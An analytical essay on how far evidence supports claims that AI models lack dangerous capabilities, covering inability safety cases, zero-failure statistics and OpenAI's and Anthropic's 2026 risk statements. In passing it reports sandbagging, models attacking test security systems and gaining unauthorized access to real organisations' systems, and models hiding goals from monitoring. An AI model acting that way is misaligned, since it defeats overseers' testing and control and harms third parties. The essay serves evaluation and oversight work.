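Nobody knows what share of "never" claims about AI have failed. Collections of AI predictions aren't random samples, and even the more systematic ones are narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in them.

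The cases support distinguishing claims about a method from claims about all machines. Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules and Fotland about brute force, and both had looked closely at how existing programs worked. Claims that extended such evidence to every digital computer, or to every model trained on text, mostly turned out wrong. A critic who understands a method can see where it fails, but can't tell from that what other methods people will invent.

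Some absolute claims still stand because they rest on proofs. Papert pointed out that no computer can draw a round square, or decide every question in a certain branch of logic, and added that people can't either. The theorem about perceptrons also holds. Other claims survive because nothing could test them. One is the claim that no machine could ever love. Dreyfus complained in 1965 that the moralists who made it neither defined the sort of machine they meant nor tried to show that it couldn't love. Nobody has refuted the claim in the sixty years since, but that is little evidence for it.

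Skeptical forecasts are more often right when the deadline is short. Predicting no change did well in the 2022 tournament, and "not this year" is usually a safe forecast for any particular breakthrough. A good record with such forecasts doesn't support "never". A person can be right every year for fifty years that no computer will beat the world chess champion that year, and still be wrong that none ever will.

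The recent numbers are stronger evidence because people gave them in advance, but they cover only a few years, during which AI improved unusually fast. Forecasters who learned from those years could now overestimate progress, the opposite of the overcorrection that followed the 1960s. Almost all of the evidence is about capabilities that a test can check, so it has little bearing on whether AI systems will be safe. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term danger they saw.

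The record helps estimate how likely an outcome is if the argument that AI can't achieve it fails, which is the term Ord and colleagues found hardest to estimate. For skills that people have and a test can check, the outcome has often turned out to be quite likely within a few decades. That makes zero a bad choice, but it isn't enough to choose between 1% and 20%. To do that, someone would need to take every "cannot" claim from, say, a single year's AI papers, write down what would refute each one, and check them all ten years later.

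## How a safety case shows that a model lacks a capability

A company that says its model cannot do something needs an argument that others can check before it decides whether to release the model, because it can't wait ten years to find out whether the claim was right. A safety case is one way to set out that argument. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Engineers start a safety case early in a system's development and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

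The simplest safety case for an AI model uses an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even with every safeguard switched off. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) compare such a model to a diamond thief who is still a baby. The owner needn't lock up the diamond or worry about the baby's intentions.

### The steps of an inability argument

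Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims:

1. A red team, meaning experts who play the attacker, has worked out how people or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks" that a model would have to be able to do in order to carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) to do them.
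4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing the tasks, whatever it learns and however people modify it while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the people and models it is standing in for.

Test results directly support only the claim that the model fails the proxy tasks. The other claims are about people, training methods and the future, and any of them could be false even if the testers recorded every score correctly. For example, Clymer and colleagues consider a model that might earn its own money on the internet and gradually acquire power. One proxy task is to open an account on an online job marketplace using a web browser. If the model can't do that, it presumably can't do the rest, unless it could make money without such an account.

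Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. They wanted to support the claim that releasing the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. They didn't replace "unacceptable" with a number because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level of risk. Instead, they made the claim more specific step by step until test results could support it, and at each step they listed doubts that could defeat it.

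| Step | Example from the template | A doubt about it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model: an attacker, a method and a target | A technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy task | Exercises in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system | Commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly |
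| Threshold | The level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Volunteers in a study may lack a real attacker's motivation |
| Evaluation | The model works alone, with hints from a tester, or alongside a human volunteer | Testers may fail to bring out the model's full ability |

Researchers set the threshold by measuring how well people do without the model. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. The developer then has to show that non-experts who use the model solve less than 40%.

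Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, assuming that a model that can't help with the simplest harmful plans probably can't help with harder ones. This assumption is reasonable for people, but a task that is hard for a person may be easy for a machine. A computer beat the world chess champion fifteen years before a neural network could classify the ImageNet photographs well.

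### "No risk of novel cyberattacks"

Most of the template concerns familiar kinds of attack, which testers can list and try. Goemans and colleagues cover unfamiliar kinds with a separate sub-claim, that the AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". This sub-claim allows no risk at all, although the main claim it supports requires only that the risk be acceptable.

The evidence they propose for this sub-claim concerns the developer's precautions rather than the model's abilities. They argue that nobody can test a model for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so the developer should monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and have an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. These precautions are sensible, but they are useful only if a novel attack might happen. They could support the claim that such an attack would do limited damage, but not the claim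 that there is no risk of one.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, filled in this part of the template with a hypothetical example, but the gap remained. In their example, no past novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either, and the developer will take the model offline within seven days. Even if all of that is true, an attack could still do $999 million in damage. The argument also uses the absence of such expensive attacks so far to predict how much damage a new kind of attack will do.

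Barrett and colleagues also point out that their method requires the developer to assess the risk from anything the monitoring might miss, even though the developer is relying on monitoring because it can't foresee what the attacks would be like.

One claim in the template, that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, should have a probability of 1. It is logically true because Goemans and colleagues define the two as opposites.

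### Confidence should fall near the threshold

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, helped write the template and published a summary of it, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*. The institute considers the argument a good one for models with low enough capabilities, but warns that confidence in it should decrease as scores approach the danger threshold. It then matters more whether the tests measure the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model performed as well as it could.

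Suppose the threshold is a score of 60%, and better tools would add ten points to any model's score. With those tools, a model that scored 20% would still be well below the threshold, but one that scored 55% would be above it. Both models passed the same safety check, so a report that gives only the result "below the threshold" leaves out the most important fact, which is how far below it the model scored.

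Clymer and colleagues call this distance the margin of safety and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin may have to be very large, since Project Naptime's scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows by 66 percentage points, even with only one attempt.

They also expect inability arguments to stop working as AI improves. A model that could automate half of all intellectual work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list. If it did, better testing couldn't fix the argument, because its conclusion would be false.

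### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task n times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If the true success rate were higher than 3/n, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

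*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations in which nobody had died. The rule works for more than about 30 cases. For example, if a surgeon has operated on 50 patients without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 6%.

A model that fails 300 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent failures.

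The Bayesian estimate used earlier, 1/(n + 2), is the probability that the next attempt will succeed, for someone who initially considered all success rates equally likely.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Bayesian probability that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 32 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 302 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,002 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3,000,002 |

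The Bayesian figure is about a third of the bound because it averages over all the possible rates, including very low ones, while the bound is a cautious upper limit. But the average depends on the prior. After 300 failures, the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives about 1 in 600. Quinn's prior, which put half his credence on a rate of exactly 0, gives about 1 in 91,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting results, and recommends a prior that reflects what people actually know. It also warns against using the upper bound in further calculations just to be cautious, because this can lead to bad decisions.

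### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average about once every ten billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure when testing a single copy is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces that to 114 years.

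Extrapolation didn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on how one program's failure rate fell as programmers removed its bugs, and extended the trend to the point where the program would be reliable enough. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

AI developers can run many tests because a model can attempt a short task in seconds and many copies can run at once. Three million attempts at such a task may be feasible. If each attempt takes an hour, the same number would take 1,000 copies about four months. The attempts also have to be independent. Running a model three million times on the same 40 exercises measures its success rate on those exercises very accurately, but gives much less evidence about the thousands of other tasks an attacker might give it.

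To show that a system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a developer has to rely mostly on an argument about what the catastrophe would require, because direct testing would take too long. For example, showing from experience alone that the system has less than one chance in ten million per year of causing a catastrophe would take about 30 million years of operation without one.

Most of the confidence must then come from beliefs held before testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that if a program runs for some period without failing, an observer with no useful prior beliefs should give it an even chance of running that long again. If the observer needs an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, they essentially have to start out believing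 that it will run that long.

A developer's good record doesn't justify such a strong belief. Littlewood and Strigini applied the 1/(n + 2) formula to methods of writing software, and it could also apply to methods of writing safety cases. If a company's last ten safety cases were all correct, and nothing else is known, the formula gives a probability of one in twelve that the next one is wrong.

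### What more trials can't reveal

Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster, cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible. Other doubts then became more important, such as whether the equipment that runs the tests and checks the answers can be trusted.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) shows how such doubts limit what testing can achieve. If the software that protects an industrial plant handles 4,603 simulated emergencies without failing, a regulator can be 99% confident that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand emergencies. This assumes that the simulations resemble real emergencies. If the regulator is only 99% sure that they do, and cautiously treats the claim as false if they don't, the total doubt rises from 1% to about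 2%. Running ten times as many simulations would almost eliminate the statistical doubt, but the 1% doubt about whether they are realistic would remain.

Tests of AI models involve several assumptions of this kind, the first being that the testers tried hard enough. How hard they have to try depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think modest effort may be enough if the attacker is unskilled. For skilled attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. Even then, a government might have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on.

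Fine-tuning can miss an ability too. Clymer and colleagues consider training on human demonstrations the best check, because reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can fail if the model rarely tries anything that works. But a model might do a task differently from the people who demonstrated it, so training on their demonstrations might not bring out the ability.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. It is harder to dismiss now that models in tests have lied to the people they were working for. If a model with the ability always hid it, testers would see the same failures as from a model without it. The likelihood ratio would be 1 however many failures they saw, so the failures would not be evidence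 that the model lacks the ability.

Even an accurate test result may become outdated, because some systems learn while in use and people keep inventing better scaffolding. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for such changes and withdraw the model if necessary. Once the developer publishes the model for download, it can't take back the copies, and anyone can fine-tune them. The same test results therefore justify less confidence in the safety of a published model.

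Finally, the tests may not resemble real use. An exercise with a hidden string is designed to have a solution, whereas a real attacker doesn't know whether the target has a flaw. Goemans and colleagues add that combining scores from separate tests may misrepresent what a model can do when it uses several skills together.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations are valuable but shouldn't be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe. They also think evaluations can't reliably predict what future models will be able to do, so a developer can't use a current model's failures on tests to show that next year's model will lack a capability.

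### Strong claims and confident claims

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities. Barrett and colleagues pursued this suggestion, first separating confidence in a claim from any probability stated in the claim. In their example, a weather forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20, a listener can be 95% confident in this one. A safety case also makes a forecast, about a system, and its readers need to know how often to expect forecasts of that quality to be right.

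Developers face a trade-off between how strong a claim is and how confident they can be in it. Their evidence might justify only low confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, but more confidence that the probability of damage above a stated amount is no more than some percentage. The second claim follows from the first, so the evidence can't justify less confidence in it.

The table illustrates the trade-off for the model that failed 300 times. It shows how confident two people should be in different claims about the model's success rate. One began by spreading credence evenly over all rates, like Rhea, and the other began with half on a rate of exactly 0, like Quinn.

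| Claim about the success rate | Even spread | Half on exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0% | 99.7% |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 99.8% |
| Below 1 in 100 | 95% | 99.98% |
| Below 1 in 50 | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

They still disagree about whether the model can ever succeed, but both are at least 95% confident that its success rate is below 1 in 100. A developer who makes this weaker claim can therefore persuade people with very different priors, while a claim that the model can never succeed convinces only people already inclined to believe it.

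### Why seven parts need 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence a safety case needs in each of its parts. They used the step in their example where the developer detects a novel attack and takes the model offline within seven days. This step depends on three claims: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within the next five, and engineers will switch off the model within one more. Each claim needs some evidence and an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, which makes six parts. The seventh is an assumption that nobody delays between activities.

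All seven parts have to hold. If the doubts about them are independent and each part has probability p, confidence in the whole is p^7. For this to reach 95%, p must be about 0.993. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gives practically the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% each come to about 5%. With 95% confidence in each part, the first method gives only 70% for the whole.

This is only a small fragment of a safety case. By the same calculation, a case with 100 parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Adding a step to make the reasoning more explicit lowers the calculated overall confidence, so a careful safety case can score worse than a vague one.

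Barrett and colleagues also tried less optimistic made-up numbers, including 60% confidence that monitoring would detect the attack in time. Multiplying the probabilities gave an overall confidence of 20%, and adding the doubts gave a lower bound of 0%. The zero means only that adding the doubts can't guarantee any confidence, not that the developer is certain to miss the deadline.

A figure like 99.3% is hard to derive. In the example, past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and managers under commercial pressure haven't followed the shutdown procedure. Experts often have no data and have to guess. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively.

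They suggest having several language models play the experts, make estimates and revise them after discussion. This would make the process easier to repeat and inspect, but if the models share a blind spot, they could make the same mistake every time. Their other proposal, to have outsiders search for flaws in the safety case, has a better record. In one case they cite, an outside review of a missile defense system found that it could launch by accident.

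They also propose scoring doubts to decide which to investigate first. The score rises with the probability that a doubt is justified and with how much confidence would increase if it proved unfounded, and falls with the effort of checking. In the example, slow detection scores 1.38 and the ignored shutdown procedure 0.85, so the team should investigate detection first. The numbers are subjective, but ranking doubts doesn't require them to be nearly as accurate as certifying that a system is safe would.

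### Whether diverse arguments can help

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms. Their calculation may be too pessimistic, since the method's developers no longer recommend it for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain that multiplying probabilities or adding doubts always gives a low figure for a long argument and barely reflects how the argument works. Their new method assigns more confidence when several sub-claims address the same worry in different ways.

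This helps little in the seven-day example, because detection, revision and shutdown aren't different ways of doing the same thing. If each part has a 95% chance of holding, the whole has between a 65% and a 95% chance, depending on how often the parts fail together. To reach 95% overall, every part would need at least a 95% chance, and exactly 95% would be enough only if the parts all failed together or not at all.

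Separate arguments for the same conclusion can justify more confidence than a single argument, because the conclusion still has support if one of them fails. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant, used two arguments for its protection software, one about how engineers had developed it and one about tests of the finished product. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider two arguments that each justify 90% confidence. If the arguments were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time, so together they would justify 99% confidence.

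They doubt that real arguments are ever independent in this way. Suppose each of two arguments leaves 10% doubt, and half of that doubt comes from a possible flaw that would ruin both. If the rest is independent, the two arguments together raise confidence only to about 95%. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

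Dependence between arguments can also help. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that someone who knows the weakness of one argument can design a second to avoid it. If the main worry about a set of tests is poor scaffolding, testing by a second team with its own tools and exercises will add more confidence than another thousand runs of the original tests.

For more capable models, the AI Security Institute expects developers to add arguments about safeguards, such as measures to prevent misuse. It notes that these arguments will usually still depend on some claim about what the model can't do. If a developer uses the same tests to show that a model is weak and to decide how strong its safeguards must be, an ability those tests missed could defeat both arguments.

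## What AI developers say they can and cannot rule out

AI developers usually give the public their conclusion about a model in a short phrase, such as "cannot rule out" or "very low risk". The phrase affects which precautions the developer takes and how much its staff and readers have to change their minds when new results come in. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised such phrases in 2026.

### OpenAI's two statements about Astra

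OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and ties safeguards to them. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

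On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Before it knew whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it would delay the release. Part of the delay came from a two-week pause in certain training runs, which OpenAI began after agents in a cyber test that did not involve Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

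*Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A model could also get that score by memorizing the answers, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it escaped from a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

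If OpenAI had instead written on August 7 that Astra was below the threshold, it could have kept handling the model as High, and its staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 days. Readers who believed the statement would also have needed much more evidence to conclude that Astra was Critical. Someone who gave that a 50% chance after reading "cannot rule out" would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 95%. Someone who took "below the threshold" to mean a 2% chance would need a ratio of 931, and someone who took it to mean zero could never reach 95% by conditioning on evidence.

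On its own, though, "cannot rule out" is a weak statement. It is true of any outcome with a probability above zero, so OpenAI could have said it about much less capable models. A company that said it about every model would never be wrong, but readers would soon stop learning anything from it. OpenAI's August statement was informative because OpenAI attached precautions to it and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to show that Astra was below the Critical threshold. But OpenAI gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast or tell whether OpenAI thought a Critical rating was likely or remote.

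OpenAI was more precise in reporting a result of zero. It ran models in a simulation of the test behind the Hugging Face incident to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests. OpenAI reported that Astra "made no such attempts in these tests" and added that the figures described test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal use. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, since even 300 without an attempt would be compatible with a rate of about 1%.

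### Anthropic's move away from ruling out

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also used to organize its assessments around thresholds. Older versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, required it to determine whether each model needed a certain level of protection. It therefore presented many evaluations as "rule-out" tests, which could show that a model was below a threshold, or "rule-in" tests, which could show that it was above one.

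Using a test threshold to rule out a capability works badly when a model scores near the threshold. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks. The tests' designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The tests could therefore no longer rule this out, but the score didn't show that the model was as good as such a researcher either.

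Anthropic had already avoided such cases for sabotage, its term for a model exploiting or tampering with the organization that uses it. Anthropic wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 that it had promised to produce such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that following its policy wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic took the precaution without first proving that the model had crossed the threshold.

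Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic explained that it couldn't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It therefore recommended that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and conceded that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic must still address whether models have crossed the thresholds, but in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it announced that it would put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on the overall level of risk.

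An overall rating is useful because it covers safeguards as well as abilities. A very capable model may pose little risk if its safeguards work, and a model below a badly chosen threshold may be dangerous. But OpenAI's staff knew what to do on August 7 because the company had set a threshold. Anthropic's policy ties protections to capability thresholds, and its table lists no protections that a rise from one overall rating to the next would trigger. According to Axios, the new version also dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

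### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's misalignment ratings concern models that act against their developers' intentions. The main worry is that a model with wide access inside a company could make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by distorting the results of safety research.

| Date | Main models | Misalignment | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Not rated |
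| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Below the threshold, with less confidence |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Low |

The first rating came from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). They avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance, when they were only describing how high they thought it was. This was candid, but it also meant that they stated no level at which the risk would have been too high.

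In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its training methods were relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests of Opus 4.6 had found no sign of them, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It wrote that none of these claims alone could rule out a dangerous model, but that all the evidence together made one very improbable. It also wrote that it couldn't definitively rule out tampering with the training data, and that a model might in principle be so cautious about getting caught that it did nothing suspicious for months. "Cannot rule out" is useful here because it shows readers where the evidence is thin.

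METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* but found significant problems with the reasoning. Anthropic hadn't said, even roughly, how often or in what way a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that the model had dangerous goals. Without that information, nobody can work out the likelihood ratio for an incident. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do. It was more confident in the rating because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

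Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview gave reasons for both lower and higher risk. The model seemed to be the best aligned that the company had released, and monitoring had improved. But it was much more capable than its predecessors and worked with more autonomy, and Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company also relied less on its good experience with earlier models, because the new one differed more from them. "Very low" covers a wide enough range that the risk can rise without leaving it, so the added words "higher than for previous models" gave readers information that the label alone didn't.

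The boundary between the labels isn't obvious even to the people who use them. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had called alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. The mismatch would have been easier to notice if the card had given numbers, such as one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A news report on Webull, a trading platform, says greater uncertainty was also part of the reason. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

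Greater uncertainty alone can justify raising a risk estimate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 if a company's assessment methods work, and one in 100 if they don't. If the company raises its estimate of the probability that the methods don't work from 1% to 10%, the overall chance of a catastrophe rises from about 0.02% to 0.11%, more than fivefold, even though nobody has seen the model do anything worse. Ord and colleagues used the same calculation for arguments that might be flawed.

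The incidents gave Anthropic good reason for such doubt. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.

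The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, before Anthropic rated that model's risk "very low but not negligible" in February. After reading the February report, METR suspected that some misbehavior remained undetected, and an important incident had indeed gone unnoticed. The incident doesn't prove the rating wrong, since such an intrusion is far from a catastrophe.

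Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". Reporting the result this way is better than writing that there were no other cases, because it describes the search and gives some idea of how well it worked. But four incidents are a small test, since a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Because Anthropic already knew about those four, the scan may also be worse at finding incidents that look different.

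In the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence. Two of these each made it "unlikely", and the other two each made it only "somewhat unlikely". Modest arguments can add up to a stronger conclusion if their errors are independent. For example, if the stronger two each divided the odds by four and the weaker two each divided them by two, together they would divide the odds by 64. But most of the four draw on Anthropic's own models and training methods, so they could share a mistake. Without numbers, a reader can't check whether the combined evidence justifies "very unlikely".

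### Sixteen people and a missing answer

Anthropic separately rates the risk that AI will automate research, including AI research, so fast that it upsets the balance of power or makes people lose control. In February it rated this risk "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate such work fully. Its benchmarks gave little support for this view, since the model had beaten the rule-out score on one set of tasks and come close to the maximum on most of another. The remaining evidence was a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model, with three months of improvements to its tools, had a better than even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it did.

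METR agreed with the rating but found this evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

METR criticized the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such questions are often badly calibrated. The coarse options may be the worst of these problems. An employee would have answered no whether they put the chance of replacement at 1% or at 45%, so sixteen employees could all have answered no while considering replacement almost as likely as not.

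Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer to a question as a no. If the missing answer was to this question and would have been no, the mistake hardly matters, because counting 15 noes instead of 16 only raises the 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes from 17% to 18%. If the person would have said yes, the bound is 26%. A single yes would also make "none" false, so missing answers should be recorded as missing.

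METR's more serious objection is to the overall argument. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research, and cause much of the same harm, long before it could do that. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. Opus 4.6's rating was correct, so the poor evidence did no damage, but the same kind of evidence would have to support a rating for the next, more capable model.

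### Saturated tests and a factor of two

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that a more capable model couldn't score noticeably higher. Such a test no longer supports an inability argument, because the model doesn't fail. It also can't show how far the model exceeds the level tested. A model slightly above that level and one far above it would both get nearly full marks, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is close to 1.

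By April, Mythos Preview had saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff impressions, which it called inherently subjective. It still concluded that the model couldn't compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one, but it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". In August, it said it was less confident than in its earlier risk reports, again because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

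Anthropic had by then revised the threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

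METR also read a private version, which was more hedged. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. If that estimate is at all uncertain, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 could be a little below one half, which few readers would guess from "not yet".

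METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. The review was part of a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the result as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic already has.

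The estimates behind "not yet", "plausibly" and "already" are all close to 2, so the disagreement is smaller than those words make it sound. When an estimate is that near a threshold, a yes-or-no statement makes small differences look large and leaves out the shared uncertainty.

### Objections to verbal ratings

Anthropic has understandable reasons for describing risk in words rather than numbers. A figure such as one in 40,000 would be more precise than anyone can justify. Anthropic wrote in February that the probabilities for automated research are hard to assess and that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. In April it acknowledged that its overall conclusion involved judgment calls.

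Anthropic and METR both described the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", but the phrase is vague enough that they may have had quite different probabilities in mind, as Kent's colleagues did when they agreed on "a serious possibility". The difference could affect decisions. Anthropic believes that the harm from automated research could be several times as great as from any other threat it covers. People might call a probability of one in 50 or one in 5,000 "low", but with that much potential harm, the two would require different precautions.

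Nobody can score these ratings either, because the logarithmic score needs a probability, and a year without a catastrophe fits "low" and "very low" about equally well. An absolute claim can at least be refuted, as the CrowdStrike crash refuted Google DeepMind's premise that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". If DeepMind had written "are very unlikely to", that crash would not have refuted the premise, and several more accidents probably wouldn't have either. The falsifiable predictions METR asks for would make safety claims easier to refute without claiming certainty.

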